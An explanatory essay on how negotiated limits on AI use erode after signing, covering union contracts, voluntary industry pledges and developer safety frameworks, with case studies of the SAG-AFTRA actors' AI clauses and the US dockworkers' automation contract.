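# Why negotiated limits on AI deployment erode after they are signed

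## What a negotiated limit on AI is, and when a party keeps to it

A negotiated limit on AI is a restriction on automation or AI use that a company or other employer, such as a university, has accepted in a contract, a joint pledge or a published policy. Some limits rule out a particular result. In 2026 Eastern Illinois University assured the union University Professionals of Illinois that it would not lay off union-represented staff "as a direct result" of generative AI tools. AFT (2026), a bargaining guide from the American Federation of Teachers, lists this clause among recent contract wins. Other limits allow a use of AI only under certain conditions. *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (Axios, 2026) reports that the contract of SAG-AFTRA, the US screen actors' union, prohibits studios from replacing an actor with an AI replica unless the actor consents. A limit erodes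 when it loses practical force over time. This can happen without anyone openly breaking a promise, so cases of erosion are difficult to spot and even more difficult to count.

Bargaining over machines is older than AI. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020), a working paper from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, collects US contract clauses going back to the 1940s. Some of the early ones let a union block a new technology. Others gave workers warning and a say, or protected their jobs and pay while the machines were introduced. UNITE HERE, a union of hotel workers, won 165 days' notice of new technology at Marriott. Generative AI became a central bargaining issue in 2023, when the Writers Guild of America struck against the film and television studios. That summer, seven AI developers gave the White House voluntary safety commitments, and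 developers have made many more such promises since.

### Three kinds of limit

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers, usually for a fixed term. It is legally enforceable in the United States, where Section 185 in the United States Code's *Liabilities of and Restrictions on Labor and Management* (2022) lets unions and employers sue in federal court over a violation. Most agreements first send disputes to grievance arbitration, in which an outside arbitrator gives a binding ruling. Both sides must agree to change the agreement before it ends. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that polices private-sector bargaining, tells employers in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* that they may not modify any term without the union's consent. An employer may likewise refuse to reopen a contract that is still running.

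A signed limit is not always legally enforceable. Under Britain's *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, courts must presume that the parties to a collective agreement did not intend it to be a legally enforceable contract, unless the agreement is in writing and states that they did. A British union whose agreement lacks that statement can protest and, within the law, strike, but it cannot sue on the agreement itself, however precise the AI clause is.

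In a joint industry pledge, several companies sign one text, often alongside governments. The White House commitments of 2023 are the early example. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that these commitments came with no penalties and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor them. The British government published a second pledge, made at a summit in Seoul, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and had added further signatories by February 2025. Most signatories are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. The pledge's strongest line, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), commits signatories "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds.

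The newest pledge is no easier to enforce. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text that nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November 2026. The developers commit to disclose known risks and build mechanisms for shutting models down. They also commit to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds a second qualifier, "as appropriate". The declaration contains no penalty or complaints procedure. The French safety group CeSIA objects that it lacks means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

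Pledges rarely include a procedure for amendment, so it is unclear who can change them. The White House changed the wording of its own. In July 2023, the commitments covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. When eight more companies signed that September, Wang and colleagues report, the scope became models more powerful than the best that the signing company itself had produced. This extended the limit to companies whose models trailed the frontier, but an equally informal revision could have narrowed it.

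The main example of a company policy that limits AI is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. It is a negotiated limit in a loose sense, because the company accepts the restriction publicly, usually under pressure from staff, customers and governments, and other people then rely on it. But the company alone writes it and can change it, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, rates such commitments as the weakest institutional design in its sample. Customers can leave, and employees can resign or go to the press, but no outsider has a right to compliance unless a statute or a separate contract creates one.

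A counterparty is the other side of an agreement, someone who can object to a breach or refuse a change. A US union fully meets this definition. A company policy has no counterparty, and the signatories of a pledge are counterparties to each other at best in name, because none of them can make another comply.

### Four forms of erosion

The plainest form is breach, in which a party does something the text forbids. At the news outlet Politico, an arbitrator found that management had violated the collective agreement through its AI tools, Allwork.Space reports, and the company later dismantled the tools.

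Reinterpretation leaves the text alone and narrows its reading. A contract clause from 1199SEIU, a US union of health care workers, obliges the employer to give 120 days' notice before buying new AI technology "when practicable". An employer that came to regard early notice as practicable less and less often would hollow out the clause without touching a word of it. (That case is hypothetical; the clause is real.)

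Amendment changes the wording of the limit itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removed its unilateral promise to pause from the third version of its safety framework. Smaller edits can matter too. In one framework that the evaluation tracked between February and August, the earlier version used "would" for its commitments, while the later one used "we may notify" for contact with law enforcement. According to the evaluation, a company that loosens its public text may be tightening its internal practice, or it may have learned that its first draft was badly calibrated. Unless the company publishes its reason, outsiders cannot tell whether it is correcting the draft or retreating from its commitment.

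A limit on AI can expire without anyone deciding to weaken it. When a US collective agreement expires, its terms continue while the two sides bargain over a new one. The NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* explains that if the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may put its last offer into effect. That offer may leave out the old AI clause. Pledges can expire too. The companies that signed the White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

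How a party can erode a limit depends on the kind of limit. An employer that wants to end a US union contract early must persuade the union, stretch the wording or risk a breach, whereas a company can amend its own policy without breaching it. Counting only breaches would therefore make company policies look more durable than union contracts.

### The arithmetic of keeping a promise

Conscience and habit keep many promises, and so does law. Economists usually begin with incentives, and for two sides who deal with each other year after year they use the theory of repeated games. The standard condition under which a party keeps to a limit is

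g ≤ p[F + δv/(1−δ)]

The left side, g, is what the party gains by breaking the limit. On the right, p is the chance that someone catches the breach and sanctions it, and F is the penalty, such as damages or the cost of removing a system. The term v is the yearly value of continued cooperation, such as a year without strikes or with staff who willingly correct the software's mistakes. The last term, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the party gives to next year compared with this one.

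The right side is the expected loss from a breach. A party that is sanctioned loses F at once, and the other side stops cooperating permanently from the next year. The lost cooperation is worth δv next year, δ²v the year after, and so on, which sums to δv/(1−δ). The party suffers these losses only with probability p, so its expected loss is p(F + δv/(1−δ)). It is better off breaking the limit if its gain is larger than that.

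As an illustration, let p be 0.5, F be 2, v be 1 and δ be 0.8. Future cooperation is then worth 0.8/0.2, or 4. Adding the penalty gives a total loss of 6, and multiplying by p gives an expected loss of 3. A breach that would bring in 2 is therefore not worth the risk.

Suppose the gain now grows by half each year. After one year it is 3, and the condition only just holds. After two years it is 4.5, and the limit fails unless the chance of detection and sanction rises to 0.75 or the penalty rises from 2 to 5. After three years the gain is 6.75, and even certain detection and sanction would not be enough, because the entire loss is only 6. Better monitoring can delay the failure of a limit, but not indefinitely if the penalty and the value of the relationship do not change after signing.

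In this example, what the agreement forbids becomes more valuable between the first year and the third, though nobody acts in worse faith or edits the text. We should expect this with AI, because a clause that keeps software away from a task costs the employer little while the software does the task badly and a great deal once it does it well. Rivals add to the pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one AI laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow, because competitors that spend less on safety can undercut them.

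A company also has no future cooperation to lose if its contract is about to run out and neither side expects another. The right side then shrinks to pF, which is 1 in the example, so even the original gain of 2 is enough to tempt the company. Impatience has a similar but weaker effect. With δ at 0.5, the right side is 1.5, so a management that cares mainly about this year's results would break the limit from the start.

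The condition is simplified. It treats a company as a single decision-maker, when the department head who gains from a breach may never bear the consequences. It also treats v as fixed, though a union that expects a breach may withdraw its goodwill early. Both p and F depend heavily on the kind of limit. A US union can bring a grievance and demand relevant information from the employer. The signatories of a pledge with no monitoring and no penalty have little to fear except embarrassment, so whether they keep to it depends mostly on v, the value they place on the good opinion of governments, customers and staff.

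### What the signers could not foresee

People often cannot agree on whether a breach has occurred, though the arithmetic assumes they can. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore studied two parties who cannot describe future circumstances precisely enough for a court to establish later which circumstances arose. The parties can see what has happened, but because the court cannot verify it, they cannot make the contract depend on it and have to renegotiate later. The outcome for each side then depends on how strong its position is at that time.

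For example, suppose Eastern Illinois University cuts posts in a year when enrolment falls and its staff also start using new AI tools. Administrators and union officials may both have a fair idea of what drove the cuts. But to apply the clause, an arbitrator would still have to work out whether the layoffs were a direct result of the tools, using budgets and memos that are mostly in the university's hands.

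Adding more words does not solve the problem. *Law Informs Code* (2022), an article on legal methods for aligning AI, says that complete contracts between people are practically impossible, though contracts are still useful for commitment. Drafters can, however, choose where to leave gaps. According to Malone, in *Automation meets arbitration*, many union agreements still refer to "technology" in general, but Kresge sees a shift towards rules for particular tools such as generative AI. General wording covers machines not yet invented but makes disputes about its scope more likely, while specific wording settles what is covered among today's tools but becomes outdated as they change. Parties sometimes leave a gap knowingly. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) observes that the 2023 writers' agreement left unresolved whether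 studios may use writers' work to train models.

A contract can also deal with developments that neither side foresees by stating who will decide what to do about them. Related work by Hart, Moore and Sanford Grossman gives great weight to this right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, the union contract requires management to notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools, so neither side had to predict what those tools would be. A notice clause, which requires one side to tell the other about a new technology a set time before using it, also avoids the need for prediction, but notice alone gives the union no say over the outcome.

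Renegotiation is more worrying because bargaining strength changes after a deal is signed. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, described this pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. A poor country wants a foreign company to open a mine, so it offers generous terms. The company spends its money on shafts and railways that it cannot take home. It then depends on the government more than the reverse, so the government demands a better deal. Both sides accepted the original terms, but those terms reflected a balance of power that the investment changed.

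Automation can follow a variant of this pattern. Vernon's investor lost bargaining power by investing, but an employer that installs new machinery may gain it, because the machinery can replace the workers it bargains with. A union can extract promises before the system works, while the company still needs workers to accept it, train on it and keep the old process going. Once the system runs and some of the workers have left, the union has less to withhold, so v in the condition above falls. If v drops from 1 to 0.5 in the worked example, the right side falls from 3 to 2, and a breach worth 2, which was previously unattractive, is now exactly at the threshold. An employer can also lose power, as Vernon's investor did. If only its current staff can operate its expensive new equipment, it loses more from each day of a strike than it did before. For any particular limit, it therefore matters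 which side's earlier move was harder to undo.

### How common such limits are

Nobody has a full count of these clauses. The largest US collection is the Berkeley Labor Center's searchable inventory, which Kresge drew from a review of over 500 contracts (*Negotiating Tech*, 2025). It contains provisions from more than 175 agreements, or roughly one in three, and the Center keeps updating it. Kresge designed it as an informational resource, so that ratio is not an estimate of the national rate.

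A survey of 1,634 US union members gives something closer to a rate. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez conducted it in January and February 2025, and Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports the results. About 38% of members said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, meaning software that assigns, tracks or judges work. The most common provision was a duty to notify workers, which 23% reported. Only 12% reported a right to correct the data that such systems collect. These figures cover a narrower subject than AI as a whole and are based on what members believe is in their contracts.

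The 42% who did not know whether their contract had such a clause may matter more. Workers who don't know about a notice clause will not complain when no notice arrives, and unless a union officer catches the omission, p in the condition above is close to zero. Hertel-Fernandez found that members who reported such clauses were more likely to say they understood the technology and had a say in its use, though he warns that the link may not be causal. He also found, contrary to his expectation, that 51% of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a clause, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025, so concern about automated management evidently predates chatbots.

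Clauses that mention AI by name are spreading quickly in at least one trade, journalism. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, reported more than three dozen newsroom agreements with AI language by May 2025. In July 2026 its president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios that 85 to 90 contracts had explicit AI provisions. If the two counts use the same definition, the total about doubled in 14 months. But unions represented only 11.2% of US workers in 2025, and just 4.4% of those in computer occupations. If the survey's 38% applied to every represented worker, which is a crude assumption, about 4% of the workforce would have a clause on automated management or surveillance.

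The best-known negotiated limits on AI are an unrepresentative sample, because a dispute usually becomes public when somebody has noticed a possible breach and had a way to pursue it. Employers who keep their word make no news, so failures look more common than they are. The failures that do make news come disproportionately from workplaces with an alert union and a working arbitration clause, which makes remedies look more reliable than they are. Well-known cases can therefore show how limits fail or survive, but they can't be used to estimate how often limits fail.

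The record for AI companies is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments and found an average of 53%. They counted only what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had not disclosed what it did. *Silent Revision* (2026) aims to measure undisclosed changes to frontier developers' safety frameworks. In one of its cases, a developer removed a commitment to delete model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In the accompanying post, the company announced that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments as a class, but did not mention this one.

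## How definitions and exceptions decide what a limit covers

If a new tool falls outside an AI clause's definitions, or inside one of its exceptions, the employer may use it freely and the union has no grounds for a grievance. The contracts of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA are an unusually clear example. The union and the Hollywood studios agreed on detailed AI definitions in 2023, and in 2026 they rewrote several that had come to look too narrow.

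### What the 2023 agreement covered

AI was a sticking point in the 2023 actors' strike, which lasted 118 days according to AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026). The resulting terms, in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), treat copies of real performers differently from invented performers.

A digital replica is a copy of an actor. It is "employment-based" if the studio has hired the actor and the actor physically took part in making it, for example by sitting for a scan. It is "independently created" if the actor is recognisable in it but the studio has not hired them for the role. For either kind, the studio generally needs the actor's consent to a reasonably specific description of the intended use. A studio that uses an employment-based replica in scenes the actor would otherwise have played in person must usually pay for the days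 the actor would have worked. It normally has to ask for consent and bargain again before putting that replica in another film.

The exceptions were broad. A studio did not need consent if the footage remained "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", nor did it need consent to adjust an actor's face and voice for a foreign-language version.

An invented performer counted as a "Synthetic Performer" only if it met four conditions. It had to give the clear impression of a real person without being recognisable as any particular one. No human could voice it, it could not be a digital replica, and the studio could not have hired an actor for the role. A studio that used one in place of a union actor owed the union notice and a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The studio did not have to give a reason, and the words "if any" meant that honest bargaining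 could end with no payment. Some members had wanted the union to refuse such performers outright. One of them, the actor and director Satu Runa, argues in Truthdig's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Contract Falls Short on AI* that "we shouldn't normalize it".

These definitions left a gap. Suppose a studio hires an actor, never scans her, and later builds a replica from footage it has already shot. The replica is arguably not employment-based, because she took no part in making it. It is not independently created either, because the studio hired her for the role, and it is not a synthetic performer, because viewers recognise her. The union could answer that acting in front of the camera is physical participation, but it would have to win that argument before the consent rules for new scenes applied.

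### Which gaps the 2026 agreement closed

By 2026 that gap mattered in practice, because studios could make replicas from a film's own footage. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which draws on the union's summary of the deal, describes how the new contract dealt with the gap and several other weak points.

| 2023 rule | What it could let through | 2026 change |
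|---|---|---|
| An employment-based replica requires the actor's physical participation | Replicas built from existing footage | These now count as employment-based replicas |
| No consent if the footage stays as "scripted" | Changes based on a script written after the scene | Only a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene counts |
| No consent for dubbing into another language | Foreign-language versions that use the actor's replica | Consent required for productions that start filming from 1 July 2027 |
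| No minimum pay for independently created replicas | Very low fees for actors with little bargaining power | The day-performer rate as a minimum, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live actor would earn them |

All four changes favour the actors, so the limit grew stronger at renewal, but the new clauses also leave gaps. Studios must now notify the union when they license performances for AI training, but only if an unaffiliated third party pays for the licence and the system is generative, public-facing and commercially available. A studio that trains an in-house model on its own film library does not have to notify the union under this clause.

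The 2026 definition of a "Synthetic", the contract's current term for an invented performer, still excludes any performer that a human voices. A producer could therefore generate a character's face and body, hire someone for a day to speak the lines, and avoid the rules on synthetics. The union would then have a short voice job in place of a longer one on set.

### The "significant additional value" test

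For performers who do meet the definition, the studios accepted much more than they had in 2023. They agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agreed that human performers would continue to do the work the contract covers. They also said they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role that a human would otherwise perform, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the picture. A producer who wants to use one must give notice and bargain on a strict schedule.

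The producer also has to show that value in comparison with a digital replica of a real actor, so it cannot simply argue that a scene is too dangerous or physically impossible for a person. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that the union would respond by asking why a replica could not do it. The actor behind a replica has to consent and is paid.

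If a producer violates any of these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that "will not necessarily be limited" to what an actor would have earned. Damages limited to lost pay could leave a violation profitable. Suppose a producer saves $45,000 by using a $5,000 synthetic instead of a $50,000 actor. If the union has an even chance of winning and the arbitrator awards only the lost pay, the producer's expected loss is $25,000. Damages would have to reach $90,000 to remove the profit, leaving aside legal costs and the studio's relationship with the union. The 2026 wording permits an award of that size, but it does not require one or supply a formula.

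Two invented productions show how the test might work. In the first, a hospital drama needs a receptionist with six lines, and the producer generates both her image and her voice to save a day's wages. The test applies because she looks like a real but unidentifiable person and an actor would ordinarily play the part. The producer might argue that the savings will pay for better sets and so add value to the production. An arbitrator would have good reason to reject that argument, because almost any synthetic performer could pass on that basis. Viewers would also see much the same receptionist either way, so the producer should lose.

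The second production is a feature film about a man who falls in love with a chatbot, which appears on his phone as a lifelike woman. The director wants a generated performer because he or she thinks the face should not belong to a real person. Crabtree-Ireland himself mentions synthetic characters as a reason producers might give. The studio's lawyers would probably first argue that the chatbot is not a "human role", so the test does not apply. The union would reply that actors have always played robots and ghosts.

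If the test did apply, a replica of a little-known actress could look identical on screen. The producer would have to argue that the audience will know how the film-makers made the face, and that this knowledge is part of the film's effect. An arbitrator could reasonably decide either way on whether that is significant additional value.

### Deterrent or loophole

Crabtree-Ireland concedes that the terms are not a complete ban, but he told AFP that they are "a very strong disincentive". He expects the process to take roughly a month, TheWrap reports, and producers would have to allow for that when they book soundstages and schedule their cast. They also cannot know how an arbitrator will interpret the test, and he considers that uncertainty a deterrent too.

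How much a month's delay deters a studio depends on the production. It could be a serious obstacle for a television series that is still rewriting scripts as it films, but it is a minor one for a feature planned a year ahead. The delay is also about the same burden whether the synthetic has six lines or the lead, so it deters studios least from replacing a lead, where an actor has most to lose. The union's summary includes damages after a violation but no bar on using the synthetic until an arbitrator rules, so a wealthy studio might go ahead and treat a possible award as a production cost.

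Critics inside the union consider the test too vague to hold and expect studios to probe its limits, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026). Insiders told TheWrap that the two sides never agreed on a definition of "significant additional value". This supports Crabtree-Ireland's point about uncertainty, but only for a while, because once an arbitrator accepts a weak justification, other producers can copy it. A strict first ruling would set a precedent in the union's favour. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, views the open wording more favourably. She thinks it lets the two sides discuss actual projects as the technology develops and write something more concrete in the next contract if they need to.

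The studios' commitment is also weaker than a promise not to use synthetics. They state only that they "do not intend" to, and a company that changes its mind in 2028 has not necessarily misstated its intentions in 2026. The arbitration clause partly fixes this, since the union's summary includes the statement of intent among the commitments the union can enforce. Even so, it is hard to say what would violate an intention. Management's lawyers may prefer to treat the whole provision as procedural. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, an update from a law firm that advises employers, describes the terms on synthetics as "a bargaining process" and does not mention the value test.

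Any gap that appears now may stay open longer than the old ones did, because the contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030, a year longer than usual. RedShark News reports that the union cannot strike over AI before then. The studios proposed the longer term, and the union accepted it in return for other gains, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Members approved the deal with 91.4% of the vote on a turnout of 19.3%, Screen Daily reports.

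The alternative to a vague test was to charge productions for using synthetic performers. Before the talks, observers expected the union to propose that any production using one pay into a compensation fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Two studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. For the union, that was a reason to settle the price early, before any studio had a working system to defend.

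A fee would have been easier to apply than the value test because nobody would have had to judge artistic merit. It would also have removed the saving on wages, however cheap the software became. But producers could still have saved on travel, sets and scheduling, and any studio willing to pay could have used as many synthetics as it liked. The fee would have protected income for a fund rather than roles, which the value test protects if arbitrators apply it strictly.

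No dispute over the test appears to have become public between ratification in June and early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the deterrent works, because studios may not have wanted to use synthetics yet, and a producer and the union could have settled a case privately. The terms have since spread to television animation. Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, reported that a new agreement includes the AI improvements from the live-action contracts and keeps its own provisions for animation performers. Members ratified it at the end of October, according to Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.

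### Naming a technology, a function or an effect

A drafter can define a limit by the technology it covers, the function that technology performs, or the technology's effect on workers. The actors' contracts contain examples of all three, which hold up differently over time.

The 2023 definition of generative AI identifies a technology, gives ChatGPT, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 as examples, and excludes "traditional AI", such as the visual effects software that studios already used. The drafters foresaw that product names would become outdated, so they extended the definition to any technology that fits the general description, whatever it is called. The exclusion is likely to cause more trouble, because as software makers build generative models into ordinary effects tools, a studio can claim to be using only its usual software. The requirement of physical participation similarly became outdated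 because it described one way of making a replica. A limit on "fully-automated" equipment, like the one in the US port contract, can lead to disputes over how much human involvement takes a machine outside the term.

Limits defined by what an AI does last longer than limits defined by the technique it uses. A synthetic performer that takes a human role does the same job whether it comes from a text prompt or a method nobody has invented yet. The parties then dispute what the AI is doing, as when Politico argued that its AI tool was not doing newsroom work.

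A clause about effects, such as Eastern Illinois University's assurance against layoffs, doesn't need to describe the technology, so new tools do not make it obsolete. But someone has to prove what caused the effect, and a ban on layoffs does not stop the employer from leaving vacancies unfilled. The 2023 actors' agreement avoids the problem of proof in its rule for extras. Studios may not use replicas of extras instead of hiring the number that the contract covers for a scene. A union representative can check compliance largely by counting the people on set, without asking about anyone's motives. However, the protection stops at that number, and the rules on replicas of extras exempt "tiling", an older technique of filming the same extras in several positions to make a larger crowd.

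The value test's standard can rise with the technology, which may help the test stay effective. Crabtree-Ireland sees very little difference in capability between synthetics and replicas. If that remains true, better software will improve both, and a producer should find it about as hard to justify a synthetic in 2030 as in 2026. Had the contract compared synthetics only with live actors, using them would probably have become easier to justify each year. The drawback is that digital replication may count as human performance under the test. An actor whose replica plays the part keeps the right to refuse and has a claim to payment, but may never work on the set.

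## How breaches are found: notice and audits in the US port contract

A well-drafted definition is of little use to a union that does not know what the employer has installed. The chance of detection and sanction, p in the condition for keeping a limit, is also low if workers see the equipment but do not complain. In 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts accused a terminal operator of breaching their contract by running an automated truck gate. The next contract set detailed rules on notice, access to software and outside audits.

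### The gate at Mobile

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. It negotiates a master contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), whose members are shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. The two sides had planned to discuss a new contract on 11 June 2024, but the union called off the talks the day before. Supply Chain Dive reported that the ILA said it had discovered a gate system that processed trucks autonomously. APM Terminals and Maersk Line, both part of the Maersk group, were allegedly using it at several ports, including Mobile in Alabama.

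The gate digitally scans trucks as they enter and leave, according to Maritime Professional's *US Port Strike Throws Spotlight on Big Union Foe*. The ILA's clerks and checkers traditionally record what comes in and goes out, and the union complained that the gate did this work without them. The union called the system "a clear violation", according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Suspends Talks, Warns of “Little Faith” in Reaching Deal On Time*. Harold Daggett, the union's president, saw no point in negotiating a new agreement while a major employer was violating the current one. Maersk replied that it remained "in full compliance" and accused the union of publicising selected details of the talks to gain leverage.

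Each side could find some support in the contract. ILA (2018), the settlement then in force, banned "fully-automated" equipment, defined as equipment "devoid of human interaction". FreightWaves' *Does the ILA have a point in objecting to automation?* cites a New York Times report that ILA members at Mobile manually checked the gate's work. If they did, the gate was only semi-automated and the ban did not apply. But the settlement also barred semi-automated equipment until both sides had agreed on staffing and worker protections. The dispute therefore depended largely on whether the union had approved the gate. FreightWaves asked both sides, but neither replied in time for publication.

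Neither Supply Chain Dive nor The Maritime Executive reports when the gate began operating. If it was in use before October 2018, an earlier contract would have governed its installation. The longer it had been running, the harder it would be to establish who had approved it, or who had noticed it and not objected.

If ILA members were checking the gate's work, some of them saw the alleged breach at Mobile every shift, and it went unchallenged. The national officers, who had the power to call off talks, seem to have learned of it later, since they spoke of discovering it and of reports from other ports. A clerk in Mobile could easily have assumed that somebody senior had agreed to the system. Local officers might also have known and preferred not to quarrel with the terminal that employed their members, though nobody has shown that they did.

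The union made its charge less than four months before the contract expired on 30 September, when a threat to strike was most effective. The timing makes Maersk's complaint about leverage plausible, but it does not affect whether the gate broke the contract. The technology article of the 2018 settlement contained no right to an audit and no daily penalty, so apart from filing an ordinary grievance, the union's main way to press its charge was to refuse to bargain.

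The contract expired without a successor, and dockworkers walked out on 1 October. USMX and its predecessors had negotiated ten contracts since 1977 without a coast-wide stoppage, according to The Maritime Executive. The strike ended after three days with a tentative agreement on wages, a 62% increase according to Lloyd's List (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that the two sides extended the old contract to 15 January and left automation unresolved. Because the dockworkers returned to work anyway, pay was probably the more urgent issue, and the strike should not be attributed to the Mobile gate.

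The two sides reached a deal on technology on 8 January 2025. According to Lloyd's List, employers dropped their automation demands in exchange for new contract language on technology. The Federal Maritime Commission's entry for the deal, *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*, records that the parties signed it on 11 March 2025.

### Notice before purchase

USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs from October 2024 to September 2030, keeps the ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction" but narrows it from fully automated "equipment" in 2018 to fully automated "container handling equipment". A gate that scans trucks arguably does not handle containers, so it might fall outside the new ban even if no human is involved. Separate rules on clerical work now cover gates. The contract also prohibits remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which load and unload ships, for its whole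 term.

The ban may not cover a machine if even one person interacts with it. For most new equipment, the union's protection therefore comes from the procedure in Article XI of the contract, which an employer must complete before buying the equipment.

The employer begins the procedure by sending a letter to the two chairs of a New Technology Committee, which has three members from each side, and to the ILA locals at the port. A model letter in the contract's appendix requires the employer to describe the technology and its effects on safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity. The employer must also propose staffing levels, explain how the work of each craft would change, and certify that it has not yet bought any of the equipment or software.

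This certification protects the union's bargaining position. An employer that has already spent millions on a system will fight any condition that makes it less useful, and an arbitrator may be reluctant to leave expensive machinery idle. If the talks come before the purchase, the employer can still change the order or drop it at little cost.

The new procedure differs from the 2018 one at almost every step.

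| Step | 2018 settlement | 2024–2030 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before purchase | None in the technology article | Written notice to the committee and the locals |
| Local talks | 90 days | 120 days, with a demonstration of up to 30 days |
| National level | 30 days for a joint subcommittee, then 30 for a four-member panel | 30 days for the joint committee |
| Final step | An outside adviser joins the panel for 15 days | Referral to arbitration within 30 days; award within 30 days of the hearing's end |
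| Continued disagreement | No stated way out, so the technology waits | The arbitrator's ruling binds both sides |

If a terminal posts its letter on 1 March 2027 and the two sides disagree throughout, local talks can last until 29 June. The committee can then try to resolve the dispute until 29 July, and the case must reach arbitration by 28 August. If the hearing takes two weeks, the award is due by 11 October, a little over seven months after the letter. The contract does not limit the length of the hearing, and both sides must agree to extend any other period.

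During the local talks, the employer may demonstrate the technology so that the union can check whether it works as claimed in the letter. The demonstration may last 30 days "or as reasonably feasible", and an employer could use those last words to extend it until it was hard to distinguish from an installation.

The final row of the table shows the union's largest concession. Under the 2018 text, the ILA could delay semi-automated equipment indefinitely by refusing to agree on staffing, but under the new text it can do so only until the arbitrator rules. Article XI does not state whether the arbitrator may reject a technology outright or only set the conditions for its use. The Maritime Executive reports Daggett's claim of "full protections against automation" and also cites press reports of a compromise. His claim is hard to reconcile with the union's loss of its indefinite veto.

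Fortune (2025) quoted a source familiar with the talks as saying that ports would have to hire new workers when they modernise. The final wording is weaker, because Article XI requires the employer to identify any new work the technology creates but contains no general duty to hire. Apart from a minimum for yard cranes, it leaves staffing to each negotiation.

Each approval applies to only one terminal. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* explains that an employer must repeat the process to use the same technology elsewhere in the same port. The committee's chairs must also approve every local agreement. The 2018 settlement already required USMX and the national union to approve such agreements, so a local could not validly accept a new system on its own under either contract.

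Minor technology that changes no job functions and reduces neither staffing nor hours can skip the full procedure, but the employer must still give written notice before buying it. Both chairs must also agree, so an employer cannot classify its own system as minor. The chairs have 15 days to decide.

### Access for clerks and an outside auditor

A dishonest or careless employer may still install something without sending a letter. Article VIII, which covers clerical work, gives the union several ways to find out.

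Some of its rules read like a response to the Mobile dispute. A gate may scan trucks, but ILA clerks and checkers must also visually confirm every truck movement there "in real time (not from a recording)". The wording suggests that a live camera feed is acceptable, and the rule sets no minimum number of clerks, so one clerk watching screens in an office might cover several lanes that once had a clerk each.

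Article VIII also prohibits employers from using automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing "for the performance of clerical functions". The next sentence, however, requires employers to bring certain technologies to the New Technology Committee, including radio tags and software that reads numbers from camera images. There would be little reason to send such software to a committee if the ban covered everything that automates a clerk's task. Employers can argue that the software only assists a clerk who still performs the function, while the union can reply that the function is reading container numbers, which the software does.

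Selected clerks also get access to the terminal operating system, the software that tracks containers and assigns moves. The contract calls this a "superuser" profile, though it is largely read-only. Management and the union agree on who receives it, for example a chief clerk or a shop steward. These clerks can review transactions by the clerks they supervise, see who has viewed or changed information, and examine major software updates before management installs them. They may also be able to see from the record whether someone outside the union, or a program, entered a transaction.

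However, the clerks may not see updates that concern cyber security or that do not change the system's "scope or functionality". The contract does not state who decides which updates fall into those categories. If management decides alone, the clerks cannot check its judgement without seeing the updates it has withheld. AI makes this exception more important because a supplier can add automated features to software that a terminal already uses, with no new machine for anyone to notice.

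If a superuser finds signs of a breach, the union local can ask for an audit. Article XI also gives the national union the right to request audits to check that new technology performs as the employer said it would. The audit must start within 60 days, and the auditor must report in writing within 30 days of finishing. The union and the employers choose the auditor jointly, whereas AI companies that allow outside evaluators usually choose them alone.

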